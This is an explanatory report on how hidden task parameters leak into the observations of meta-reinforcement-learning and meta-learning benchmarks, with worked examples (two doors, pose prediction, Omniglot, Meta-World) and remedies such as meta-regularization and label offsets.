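# How hidden task parameters leak into the observations of meta-reinforcement-learning and generalization benchmarks

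## What a hidden task parameter is, and what it means for one to leak

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. At each step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward and the next observation. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. Interaction is divided into episodes, each of which begins in a state drawn from that distribution.

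Learning this way takes a lot of experience. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a standard algorithm starting from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of steps to learn to reach one goal on a plane. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) does most of this learning in advance, by training an agent on many tasks so that it adapts quickly to a new one. Each task is an environment drawn from a distribution, with its own rewards or dynamics. The survey's running example is a robot chef that practises in many kitchens and then has to find the cutlery in a customer's kitchen.

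The agent meets each new task in a trial, which is a run of consecutive episodes in the same task. It may keep its memory across these episodes. Adaptation means improvement within a trial that comes from experience in that trial. RL², a widely used design, adapts using a recurrent neural network that takes the current state, the previous action and the previous reward as input. The network's internal state carries over between episodes until the trial ends.

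Tasks often differ only in a few numbers. A hidden task parameter is a quantity that differs between tasks and that the designer meant the agent to infer from experience. For example, *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of Wind, a small navigation benchmark, in which the agent moves a point on a plane by up to 0.1 per step along each axis. A constant wind of up to 0.08 along each axis also pushes the point, and the goal lies on the unit circle. The wind and the goal differ between tasks, and the agent sees neither. It observes only its own position and a flag that marks the start of a new episode.

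The name "hidden parameter Markov decision process" goes back at least to *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013). *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) defines it as a Markov decision process (MDP) whose transition probabilities and reward function depend on an unobserved value z. With z fixed, this is an ordinary MDP, so an agent that knew z would face a standard RL problem. All the extra difficulty comes from having to find out z.

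### Why the best agent acts on a belief

At the start of a trial in Wind, a goal on the left and a goal on the right produce the same observation but require opposite actions. This makes the problem a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state. *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference* (Humplik, Galashov and colleagues, 2019) defines the state of this POMDP as a pair (x, w), where x is the ordinary state, which the agent sees, and w is the task, which it doesn't. The task w is drawn from a distribution p(w) at the start and then stays fixed.

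An agent in this position can still keep track of how probable each task is, given everything that has happened so far. That probability distribution is its belief, and working it out from the observations, actions and rewards of the trial is task inference. Bayes' rule gives the belief after t steps:

$$p(w \mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; p(w)\; p_0(x_0 \mid w) \prod_{t'=0}^{t-1} P(x_{t'+1} \mid x_{t'}, a_{t'}, w)\; R(r_{t'} \mid x_{t'}, a_{t'}, x_{t'+1}, w)$$

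Reading from the left: how common task w is to begin with, how likely task w was to produce the very first state, and then, for each step, how likely task w was to produce the observed movement and the observed reward. The agent's own action probabilities do not appear. They cancel, because a policy with no access to w is equally likely to act as it did whatever w is. (That step fails if whoever chose the actions knew the task, which matters for logged data.)

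Humplik and colleagues prove that no fact about the past can improve the agent's next action beyond what the current state and the belief already provide. A good guess at the task does not do as well as a full belief. They compared their agent with PEARL, an earlier method that samples one plausible task per episode and acts as if it were the true one. The agents had to find a target somewhere on a semicircle. PEARL's agent walked to a single point in each episode and started over when it found nothing. The belief-based agent swept as much of the arc as it could in each episode, skipped the parts it had already covered, and adapted much faster.

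Nobody can compute the exact belief outside very simple problems, so in practice a network learns an approximation. The exact belief still matters here because it determines how well an agent could do with the information the designer meant it to have.

### What counts as a leak

A leak is any unintended route by which an observation carries information about a hidden task parameter or the task's identity. "Information" has its technical sense. The mutual information between the task w and an observation o is

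$$I(w; o) = H(w) - H(w \mid o),$$

the number of bits by which seeing o reduces uncertainty about w on average. If it is zero, o is useless for guessing w.

A positive value alone does not establish a leak. Late in an episode of Wind, the agent's position legitimately carries information about the wind, because the wind has been pushing the agent around. The definition counts only unintended information as a leak, which leaves room for two legitimate sources of task information.

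Sometimes the designer shows the agent the task on purpose. In multi-task RL the agent receives a true description of the task as part of its input, which is why Beck and colleagues call it an easier version of meta-RL. A designer can also show only part of the task, and only during training. In Humplik and colleagues' Numpad environment, a rolling robot has to discover a secret sequence of tiles on a 3×3 grid. During training they showed the agent a randomly masked copy of the sequence so that it could learn useful movements early. They showed it none of the sequence at evaluation, so the reported score does not depend on the agent having that information at test time.

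The other legitimate source is evidence the agent gets by acting. It tries something, and the outcome is more likely under some tasks than others. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of agents that adapt without changing their network weights, makes a similar distinction. It argues that conditioning on a prompt is not enough, because the input must contain evidence the model can use to change its later decisions.

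Earned evidence is easiest to separate from a leak in the first observation of a trial. The agent has not acted yet, so any information about w in that observation was either displayed deliberately or leaked. The factor p₀(x₀ | w) in the formula above describes how the first state depends on w. The formalism allows this dependence. Beck and colleagues list the distribution of starting states among the things that commonly vary between tasks, and an ideal Bayesian agent will use any information the first state carries about w. Whether that information counts as a leak depends on what the benchmark was meant to test, which the formalism does not specify.

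Later observations are harder to assess, because one image can mix the consequences of the agent's actions with a cue that nobody meant to include. Designers try to close the obvious channels. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026), for example, states that task identifiers, hidden layouts and evaluator labels never enter the input of any policy it compares. That guarantee is useful, but it covers only the channels the designers thought of. A footnote in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that an agent without explicit access to the quantities that distinguish its tasks might still be able to observe them implicitly.

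The idea resembles an older one in data mining. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the prediction target that should not be legitimately available. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) describes features that carry "unintended or shortcut information" about the label. If the hidden task parameter replaces the label, these definitions nearly match that of a leaked task parameter. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) describes the standard definition as also requiring that the information would not be available when the prediction is made. This condition needs care in meta-RL, because the same fact about the task can be illegitimate at the first step and legitimate a few steps later, once the agent has used those steps to discover it.

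A leak matters only if the best action depends on the leaked parameter. If the colour of the floor reveals a robot's mass but the best action is the same for every mass, the agent gains nothing from the leak.

### Two doors

A toy example shows how a leak can look like adaptation. An agent faces two doors. Each is equally likely to be the correct one, and the correct door stays the same for the whole trial. A trial has five episodes, and in each episode the agent opens one door and gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

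With perfect task inference, the agent guesses in the first episode and is right half the time. It learns which door is correct from either result, since a 0 from the left door means the right door is correct. It then collects 1 in each of the remaining four episodes, for an expected total of 0.5 + 4 = 4.5.

A reactive policy, by contrast, chooses its action from the current observation alone, without memory. The doors look the same in every trial, so it can do no better than 0.5 per episode, or 2.5 in all. (Researchers call tasks like these, which demand different actions on the same input, mutually exclusive; the pose-prediction case depends on this idea.) The "current observation" has to exclude the previous action and reward, which RL² and most of its relatives receive as input, because a policy that sees them can stay with a door that was rewarded, switch away from one that wasn't, and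 get the full 4.5 with no other memory.

Now suppose the wall has a blue or red tint, which the environment sets at the start of the trial and keeps throughout. In 90% of trials, the tint matches the correct door, with blue for left and red for right. Before seeing the tint, the agent has 1 bit of uncertainty about which door is correct. Afterwards about 0.47 bits remain, so the tint provides about 0.53 bits of information. A reactive policy that follows the tint is right with probability 0.9 in every episode and earns 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 on average.

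That equals the score of perfect inference, even though the policy has inferred nothing. An agent that uses both the tint and the reward does better, scoring 0.9 + 4 = 4.9, because it follows the tint in the first episode, checks the reward, and is certain from then on.

| Expected reward in episode | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive policy, no tint | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
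| Perfect inference, no tint | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Reactive policy, follows the tint | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Inference plus tint | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.9 |

An agent using only lawful information can reach an expected score of at most 4.5, which is the no-leak ceiling. An average reliably above 4.5 means that something leaked or that the scoring has a bug. An average at or below 4.5 could occur with or without a leak, as the two rows that tie at 4.5 show. In most real benchmarks nobody knows the ceiling, because finding it would mean solving the intractable belief problem.

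*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) uses a related measure. It compares the score of a memoryless agent with the score achievable with perfect memory or the full state, and counts an environment as useful for testing memory if the second score is higher. In the two-door game, memory adds 2 points without the tint (4.5 − 2.5) but only 0.4 with it (4.9 − 4.5). So the leak not only inflates one policy's score but also removes most of the reason to learn inference.

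The shorter the trial, the less reliable a tint has to be to match perfect inference. Over n episodes, an agent with perfect inference earns n − 0.5 on average, and an agent that follows a tint that is right with probability q earns qn, so the two tie at q = 1 − 1/(2n). The tint has to be right 95% of the time to tie over ten episodes, but only 75% of the time over two.

The two agents earn the same total, but their episode-by-episode rewards in the table differ. The inferring agent averages 0.5 in the first episode and 1 in each later one, while the tint follower averages 0.9 throughout. Individual trials also differ. The tint follower earns 5 in nine trials out of ten and 0 in the tenth, whereas the inferring agent always earns 4 or 5. *VLRLA* (2026), which studies robot-control models that improve over repeated attempts, reports its results episode by episode and shows the dependence on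 experience directly. With the interaction history zeroed out, success stayed near zero, with no sustained improvement across episodes. Zeroing out the history in our example would reduce the inferring agent to 0.5 per episode and leave the tint follower at 0.9.

Curves can miss both adaptation and leaks. In Wind, an agent can work out the wind exactly after one step by subtracting the old position and the action from the new position. It can therefore adapt fully within the first episode without using a leak, and a comparison between episodes won't show that adaptation. The curve in the fourth row of the table rises, as it should with adaptation, even though there is a leak. The leak is visible in the first episode, where the agent scores above 0.5, which it could not do without a cue.

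In *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) ran an experiment much like the two doors. It used two slot-machine arms, one of which always pays 1, and trials of ten episodes with one pull each. Their RL² agent averaged 9.5 per trial, with 0.5 from a random first pull and 9 from choosing the right arm every time after that. They also trained an agent whose memory they wiped between episodes, but to which they revealed the task's identity from the second episode on. It behaved the same way and also averaged 9.5. Alver and Precup take this as evidence that RL² carries a belief about the task between episodes, which seems right. But it also means that a leak that starts only after the first episode would produce the same total and the same curve as real inference. Telling the two apart takes other tests, several of which are covered in the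 later comparison of methods.

### Leaks that persist and leaks that hold only in training

Benchmarks usually train an agent on one set of tasks and test it on another, so it matters whether the cue is still informative in the test tasks. The tint in the example is, because it matches the correct door 90% of the time in every training and test task. A leak that persists like this inflates the test score, and holding out tasks does not reveal it.

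Suppose instead that each of 100 training tasks has its own random wall pattern, unrelated to the correct door. The pattern carries no information about the door over the whole distribution of tasks, but a large enough network can memorize which door goes with each of the 100 patterns. A reactive policy that does so earns 5.0 per training trial, half a point more than perfect inference, so training will favour it. On new patterns its score falls back to 2.5. A training-only leak like this shows up as a generalization gap, a difference between the scores on training tasks and on new ones. The low test score is accurate, but the training score could be mistaken for evidence of adaptation.

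Memory may not help such an agent, because it never needed to use feedback in training. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must name it, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer and as many attempts as it needs. On the training pictures, the agent learned to answer correctly at once. On a new picture, it either got the answer right immediately or repeated the same wrong answer at every step. Two variants of the agent, one guessing at random after a first mistake and one working through the labels by elimination, scored the same in training and better on new pictures. The picture is the intended input, so nothing leaks in this example, but an agent that relies on a leak can fail in the same way.

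Whether a leak is training-only or persistent depends partly on the agent. In another example from Ghosh and colleagues, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that identifies the enclosure with certainty. In the training zoos, reading the map is always better because the robot can learn those particular maps perfectly. The map of a new zoo is just as accurate, but the robot may misread it, and if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would do better to peek. With enough training zoos, it would learn to read maps properly. A cue that is valid in every task can therefore behave like a training-only leak for an agent that has seen, say, twenty tasks, and like a persistent leak for one that has seen twenty thousand. The seven cases that follow include both kinds.

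## Pose prediction: when the input already identifies the task

The clearest account of how a learner comes to skip task inference is from supervised meta-learning, where the learner takes no actions. In each task, it receives a few labelled examples, the task data D, and must predict the label of a new input x*. As in meta-RL, the learner is tested on new tasks and is supposed to infer from D what is specific to each one.

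Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, pointed out that this works only if the training tasks are mutually exclusive, which most earlier methods assumed. Tasks are mutually exclusive if no single function from inputs to labels solves them all. Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, give the example of one task that labels dogs 0 and cats 1 and another that reverses the labels. A picture of a dog doesn't determine its label, so the learner has to use D. If the second task had labelled horses and cows instead, one function could solve both. A large enough network can then reach a low training loss from x* alone, and the loss doesn't penalize it for ignoring D.

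Yin and colleagues call this the memorization problem. In its complete form,

$$I(\hat y^*; D \mid x^*, \theta) = 0,$$

where ŷ* is the prediction and θ the trained weights. Once the input and the weights are fixed, changing the task data doesn't change the prediction. This does harm only if the true label of a new task depends on D much more than the prediction does. If x* settled the label in new tasks too, ignoring D would cost nothing.

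Memorization differs from ordinary overfitting because the network fails on new tasks but may do perfectly well on fresh inputs from the training tasks. Holding out some examples of each training task will therefore not reveal the problem.

### Fifty objects and their reference orientations

Yin and colleagues built a benchmark to demonstrate this. They took 65 3D models of objects such as aeroplanes and sofas, and rendered 100 greyscale images of each one lying on a table at random orientations. Each object is a task, and the label is the object's orientation relative to that object's own reference orientation, on a scale from 0 to 10. The learner gets 15 labelled images of an object and must label 15 more. They used 50 objects for training and 15 for testing.

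The label is y = a − c, wrapped around at the ends of the scale, where a is the direction the object points and c, the hidden task parameter, is its reference direction. One labelled image is enough in principle to find c, since c = a − y. But each training object looks different, so a network can recognize the object and use the c stored in its weights, ignoring the labelled images. Such a network has no stored c for a new object and has not learned to infer it from labelled images.

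They tested two standard methods. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) learns a set of initial weights and adapts them to each task with a few steps of gradient descent on D. A conditional neural process (CNP) keeps its weights fixed and compresses D into a summary, which it feeds to the predictor along with x*. On new objects, MAML had a mean squared error of 5.39 and the CNP 8.48. If the labels are spread evenly from 0 to 10, always answering 5 gives an error of about 8.3, so the CNP did no better than a constant guess, even with fifteen labelled images. MAML probably did better because its gradient steps use D whether or not it learned to do so during training.

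Yin and colleagues' regularized versions reduced these errors to 2.26 and 2.89. An error of 2.26 still means a typical miss of about 1.5 units on the ten-unit scale, so the task was far from solved. Models that memorized also had lower training error than models that adapted, so choosing the model with the lowest training error would pick the wrong one.

Yin and colleagues also ran a simpler experiment, in which the task was to predict points on a sine wave whose amplitude differed between tasks. Both methods solved it easily. When the amplitude was added to the input as a code, which identified the task, both methods memorized. At test time the code was random, and the CNP predicted the curve that matched the code, regardless of the labelled points. The code was the only addition, so it almost certainly caused the failure.

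### Making memorization expensive

A prediction can draw on the input x*, the weights θ and the task data D. Ideally, training would directly maximize how much the prediction depends on D, but this is intractable because it requires averaging over all the task data the learner might have received. Yin and colleagues instead restrict the other two sources. They reason that a network that has memorized fifty reference orientations must store them in its weights, while one that infers the orientation from D needs to store only the method for doing so.

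Their meta-regularization works as follows:

1. Split the weights into θ, which process the input before any adaptation, and θ̃, which make use of the task data.
2. Replace each weight in θ with a normal distribution whose mean and variance are learned, and draw a fresh value from it whenever the network runs.
3. Add a penalty for the distance between these distributions and a standard normal distribution.
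4. Leave θ̃ unpenalized.

The training objective becomes

$$\text{prediction loss} \;+\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0, I)\big),$$

where q(θ) is the learned distribution and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures its distance from the standard normal. This divergence is an upper bound on the information about the training tasks that θ can hold. A weight that is pure noise around zero costs nothing, whereas a weight that has to take a precise value is expensive. Getting the reference orientation from D avoids that cost. With β too small the network memorizes, and with β too large it can't store enough to do the task at all.

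In the sine-wave experiment, the penalty drove the weights on the amplitude code close to zero, so the leaking input had almost no effect on the network's output.

Where the penalty is applied matters a lot. Bayes-by-Backprop, an existing method that also uses random weights, penalizes all of them, and it left the CNP's error on new objects at 7.73. Ordinary weight decay left it at 6.86. Yin and colleagues also tried limiting the information in the network's internal encoding of x*, but this sometimes failed. They argue that the encoder can work out the answer itself and pass on only that. The answer is one number, so it takes few bits and can fit within the limit. The function that computes it from memory is complicated, however, so a penalty on the weights still discourages memorization.

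They also offer a theoretical guarantee. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error on new tasks is at most the training error plus

$$\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2(K-1)}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2(n-1)}}\right)\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}+\log\tfrac{n(K+1)}{\delta}},$$

with n training tasks and K query examples in each. This explains the form of the penalty, but it guarantees very little here. With n = 50, K = 15 and δ = 0.05, the added term is already about 0.9 when the divergence is zero, and it passes 1, where the bound is empty, at a divergence of about 2.2. The case for the method rests on the experiments.

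### Shuffled labels and random offsets

Image classification had a safeguard before anyone formalized the problem. Designers randomly reassign the label numbers for each task, so a dog might be class 3 in one task and class 1 in the next. *Meta-Learning via Feature-Label Memory Network* (2017) explains that this stops the model from slowly learning in its weights which label belongs to which kind of sample.

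Yin and colleagues removed the safeguard of random labels from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, by giving each character a fixed label. In tasks with twenty characters and one example of each, MAML classified 99.2% of the training queries correctly *before* adapting to the task data, but only 7.8% of the queries on new characters after adapting. Their regularized version scored 5.0% before adapting, which is chance, and 83.3% on new characters after adapting.

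Fixed labels allow memorization but don't always cause it. Rajendran and colleagues also fixed the labels on Omniglot, with five characters per task, and MAML still reached 98.1% accuracy on new characters. Their task was easier, and they stopped training early, at the best validation score. On Mini-ImageNet, a harder dataset of photographs, fixed labels lowered accuracy to 30.2%. Shuffling the labels within the same fixed groups of classes raised it to 42.7%, and drawing new groups as well raised it to 46.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from breaking the link between image and label, and only a little from the greater variety of tasks.

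Some failures with fixed labels had another cause. Rajendran and colleagues distinguish memorization from learner overfitting, in which the model uses the task data but in a way that works only for the training tasks. On Mini-ImageNet, which of the two occurred depended on the random seed. A similar pattern appears in Yin and colleagues' results with five examples per class. MAML's accuracy before adaptation was near chance, at 21.0%, which rules out memorization, yet it still did worse on new classes than the regularized version (41.6% against 53.8%). Low accuracy before adaptation therefore doesn't show that the adaptation will generalize.

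Shuffling needs a set of interchangeable labels, and an angle isn't one. Rajendran and colleagues' answer, which they call meta-augmentation, is to draw a random number ε for each task and add it to every label in that task, in the task data and the queries alike. They compare ε to an encryption key that the learner has to recover from D before it can label x*. If the original label can be recovered from the new one and ε, then

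$$H(Y' \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) + H(\varepsilon),$$

so the uncertainty about the label given the input rises by exactly the entropy of the key. Four equally likely offsets add 2 bits, which the learner can get only from the task data.

In pose prediction, y = a − c, so adding an offset ε to every label is the same as moving the reference direction to c − ε. The object looks the same but has a new hidden parameter, which weakens the leak. The regularizer leaves the leak in place and penalizes the model for using it.

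*Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation* gives these mean squared errors on new objects:

| Method | Original labels | With random offsets |
|---|---|---|
| MAML, with weight decay | 5.39 | 4.99 |
| MAML, no weight decay | 3.74 | 2.34 |
| MAML with random weights and penalty (β = 0.001) | 2.41 | 1.71 |
| MAML with random weights, no penalty (β = 0) | 2.80 | 1.61 |
| CNP | 8.48 | 2.51 |
| CNP with meta-regularization | 2.89 | 2.51 |

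The original comparison was somewhat unfair to MAML, because removing weight decay cut its error from 5.39 to 3.74. Rajendran and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the 2.26 for regularized MAML and got 2.41, possibly because they had missed a setting. The regularizer still helps, but by less than first appeared. They describe the two remedies as complementary, and offsets do improve the regularized models. But once the labels have offsets, the regularizer adds no visible benefit. The CNP scores 2.51 with or without it, and MAML does slightly better without it (β = 0).

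The amount of randomness also needs tuning, since continuous offsets made MAML underfit. In one of the referee reports that NeurIPS (2020) published with the paper, a reviewer objected that raising the conditional entropy can't be sufficient, because giving every image an independent random label would also raise it but leave nothing to learn. The key therefore has to be shared across the whole task.

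Later methods try to discourage memorization without changing the labels. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava, 2021) rewards the model for reaching different parameters after adapting to different tasks. *Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting* (Gogoi, Tiwari and Verma, 2024) adds noise to the gradient so that training is less likely to settle on the single function that fits every task. Both are less direct than the offset, because a model can reach different parameters for different tasks, or avoid that single function, without learning to use D well.

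### When there are too many tasks to memorize

A designer can also add tasks until memorizing them stops being practical. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made tasks from one set of handwritten digits by pairing a random scrambling of the pixels with a random relabelling of the digits. When the number of pairs is limited, a network can infer the relabelling from the scrambled image alone. They confirmed this by training a plain classifier that saw one image and no task data. The classifier could fit many tasks at once, and the number grew in proportion to the size of the network.

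A transformer that did see the task data went through three phases as the number of training tasks grew. With few tasks, it memorized them and did not improve as it saw more examples. With more tasks, it improved with examples, but only on tasks from training. It learned new tasks only when trained on at least 8,192 tasks, whereas pose prediction has only fifty objects. The middle phase is another reason not to rely solely on whether performance improves with more examples.

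Recent work finds the same trend in other settings. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that greater task diversity consistently moves transformers from memorizing to generalizing, in problems that include linear regression. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) finds that greater diversity narrows the performance gap between training tasks and new ones for two kinds of learner, though for one of them this is partly because performance on the training tasks gets worse.

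### What changes when the agent gathers the data

The condition for memorization carries over to RL almost unchanged. If one reactive policy can solve every training task, as it can in the two-door game when the tint is fully reliable, training gives the agent no incentive to infer the task. Yin and colleagues list both label shuffling and leaving goal information out of the input as ways to make tasks mutually exclusive.

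In pose prediction, however, the model receives the fifteen labelled images whether or not it uses them, and they always contain the answer. In RL, the context can be the agent's own history of observations and actions in the new task, as *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. An agent that has learned to follow a cue straight to the goal has had no reason to learn to explore. When the cue fails, it may repeat one mistake, like the clothing-naming agent of Ghosh and colleagues, and collect almost no data that would identify the task, so even a perfect inference module could infer little. A remedy therefore has to make the agent attend to its context and also teach it to fill that context with useful data.

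The offset trick doesn't transfer directly either. Adding the same constant to every reward in a fixed-length episode doesn't change which actions are best, so it doesn't make the tasks mutually exclusive. The equivalent is to redraw the hidden parameter while keeping the appearance fixed, for instance by putting the goal somewhere new in a room that looks the same. This is easy in a simulator if the designer has noticed the cue.

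In pose prediction, the input identifies the task only during training, so testing on new objects exposes the leak. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similarly demanding test in RL, using slot-machine problems whose best arms are the opposite of those in training. With its weights frozen, the agent still scored higher as its context grew, which memorized answers can't explain. Other RL benchmarks leak the task during testing too. In robot manipulation, for example, the object on the table can identify it.

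## Meta-World: visible goals, objects and starting positions

Meta-World is a benchmark of 50 jobs for one simulated robot arm, such as closing a door, opening a drawer, or picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. Its observations could reveal the task through the goal's coordinates, the objects on the table, or an object's starting position. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) describe the current version in *Meta-World+*. They released it after years of undocumented changes had made published results hard to compare.

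Meta-World's documents call each of the 50 jobs, such as pushing an object, a task. This report calls each job a task family because it uses "task" for a single environment instance, such as pushing an object from one particular spot to another.

All families share one format, so a single network can attempt any of them. An action consists of four numbers: three move the gripper and one opens or closes it. An observation consists of 39:

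| Numbers | Content |
|---|---|
| 3 | Position of the gripper |
| 1 | How far the gripper is open |
| 7 | Position and orientation of the first object |
| 7 | Position and orientation of the second object, or zeros if there is none |
| 18 | The same 18 numbers from the previous step |
| 3 | Position of the goal |

(*State Space*, part of the documentation from the Farama Foundation, which hosts the benchmark, instead gives the observation's length as nine, although the table below lists 18 numbers. The nine is probably left over from an older format.) The observation includes no camera image and no name for the task family.

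Meta-World combines the families into several benchmarks. ML1 uses a single family and varies the goal. According to the Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions*, ML1's training tasks correspond to 50 random initial object and goal positions, and testing uses 10 held-out positions. ML10 trains the agent on 10 families and ML45 on 45, and each tests it on five families not used in training. In the multi-task benchmarks, MT10 and MT50, the agent trains and is tested on the same families and receives a code identifying the current one.

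The score is the average success rate over all test tasks. In their meta-RL experiments, McLean and colleagues gave the agent ten episodes to adapt and then scored three more for each goal. This is a reasonable way to measure performance after adaptation, but it leaves out the first episode, where the leak in the two-door example was clearest.

Scores also depend on the version of Meta-World, which has had two sets of reward functions. McLean and colleagues found papers comparing scores across the two. The older rewards for pick-and-place reach about 1,200 per step, while the newer ones reach 10. One multi-task method, PaCo, solved 26.2% of MT10 with the older rewards and 73.6% with the newer ones. RL² also did much worse on the older rewards, while MAML did about equally well on both. A gap between two published scores may therefore have nothing to do with adaptation. Claims about the hidden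 parameters need the same caution, because the rules for goals and starting positions may also have changed between versions.

### Are the goal coordinates hidden?

The last three numbers of the observation are the goal, so ML1 tests task inference only if they are hidden. This is usually done by goal masking, which sets them to zero.

According to McLean and colleagues, the agent sees the goal in multi-task RL, while in meta-RL the goal coordinates are zero. That rule would cover ML1, ML10 and ML45. In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) instead mask the goal in ML1 but show it in ML10 and ML45, and they call this the standard convention of the methods they compare against.

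Other descriptions don't fully settle whether ML10 and ML45 hide the goal. The Farama Foundation's documentation states that ML1 leaves out the goal, but for ML10 and ML45 it mentions only that the agent gets no task ID. *AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023), which introduced a transformer agent with a long memory, describes masking the goal as the way Meta-World turns goal-reaching problems into meta-RL problems, without mentioning an exception. *AMAGO-2* (Grigsby, Sasek and colleagues, 2024) describes ML45 as a merger of 45 meta-RL problems, each with a goal that the agent can't observe. So "standard" is too strong, because at least on paper there are two conventions for ML10 and ML45, and they produce different problems under the same name. A written description can also differ from the code behind a result, so anyone comparing ML45 scores from two papers should check what each agent received.

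| Setting | Still hidden | What success can show |
|---|---|---|
| ML1, goal masked | The goal | Finding a goal within a known family |
| ML1, goal shown | Nothing the agent needs | Learning one skill for many goals |
| ML10 or ML45, goal masked | The family and the goal | Some mixture of recognising the job, finding the goal and transferring skills |
| ML10 or ML45, goal shown | The family | Recognising the job and transferring skills |
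| MT10 or MT50 | Nothing the agent needs | Learning many skills at once |

Forgetting to mask the goal in ML1 would be the most serious mistake, because a reactive policy could then read the goal from the observation and go there, both in training and on held-out goals. The held-out score would look excellent despite the leak.

ML10 and ML45 show the goal deliberately, so it is not a leak, and there is a good case for showing it. McLean and colleagues describe the aim of these benchmarks as learning general skills and then combining them in new ways on unseen families. The Farama Foundation's documentation adds that the designers chose training families that resemble the test families in structure. If the aim is transfer, hiding the goal makes failures harder to interpret. A robot that fails to put an object on a shelf may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but not know where to put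 the object.

The way Najar and colleagues construct a trial also fits the choice to show the goal. All episodes of a trial in ML10 or ML45 belong to the same family, but the object and the goal may move between episodes, so a goal found in the first episode might be useless in the second. The agent can carry forward its knowledge of the family, which it still has to learn when the goal is shown.

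Masking the goal probably makes little difference in some families. The *State Space* page distinguishes families with one object and a variable goal, such as reaching, pushing and pick-and-place, from families with two objects and a fixed goal, such as hammering. An agent can store a fixed goal in its weights, so hiding the coordinates would conceal nothing. (The *Benchmark Descriptions* page mentions random goal positions throughout ML10, so the goal may no longer be fixed in every such family.) In other families, the agent can presumably infer the goal from what it sees. If a drawer slides out by a set distance, for example, the position of the closed drawer determines where its handle should end up. The mask matters most when the goal could be anywhere, as in reaching, pushing and pick-and-place, the three families that the documentation lists for ML1.

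An experiment by Najar and colleagues gives some idea of how much difference a visible goal makes. They tested METTA, an agent that has a memory that keeps training during an episode and also stores a summary of each finished episode. When they switched off the training within episodes and kept the summaries, test performance on ML10, with the goal shown, hardly changed. On the pushing family of ML1, with the goal masked, success in the first episode dropped sharply. It rose over later episodes but was still below the full agent's after 25 episodes.

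Their explanation is that when an agent sees the goal, its main task is to identify the family, which is easy once it has learned the families. This is plausible, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of the goal coordinates, because ML10 and ML1 differ in more than the mask. ML10 has ten training families and ML1 has one. Training the same agent on ML10 twice, once with the goal and once without, would be a cleaner comparison.

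### What the objects reveal about the family

When the goal is visible, the agent only has to infer the task family, and it may be able to see that too. AMAGO-2 (Grigsby et al.) suggests, but doesn't test, that an agent might tell pick-and-place from door opening after one observation of the objects on the table. The paper makes this remark while discussing why ML45 is difficult. It argues that two families usually differ more visibly than two goals within a family, so adding families should not make task inference much harder.

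The observation format partly supports the remark. The agent gets the position and orientation of an object, but isn't told whether it is a door or a block. These numbers can still help it identify the task. If the second object's seven entries are all zero, the family has only one object, and the agent has learned up to one bit before moving, out of the roughly 3.3 bits needed to identify one of 10 equally likely families or 5.5 bits for one of 45. A door handle also probably starts at a different height from an object lying on the table. The starting state can reveal the goal too. ML10 doesn't tell the agent whether to open or close a drawer, but if the drawer starts closed, the task is presumably to open it.

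Other families are harder to tell apart. Reaching, pushing and pick-and-place all involve one object and a varying goal. If the object starts in the same region in all three and the goal is masked, the first observation might look the same in each while the right actions differ. These families would then be mutually exclusive, and the agent would need feedback to know whether to move the object or ignore it. Showing the goal could reduce this ambiguity, because a goal well above the table rules out pushing, assuming pushing goals lie on the table.

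So the leak through objects follows from the format for some pairs of families and is doubtful for others. A plain classifier that predicts the family from only the first observation of each episode would measure the leak directly, with no need to train an RL agent. Kirsch and colleagues checked their digit tasks in a similar way, using a classifier without task data.

It is less clear whether this counts as a leak. According to the documentation, ML10 and ML45 withhold the task ID so that the agent has to identify the task from experience. If "experience" means acting and observing the result, an object that identifies the family at the first step defeats that purpose. But the benchmark can't hide the objects, because a robot needs to know where an object is to pick it up, and recognising a door by sight isn't really cheating. Either way, the safer conclusion is that success on a familiar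 family in ML10 or ML45 is weak evidence of task inference.

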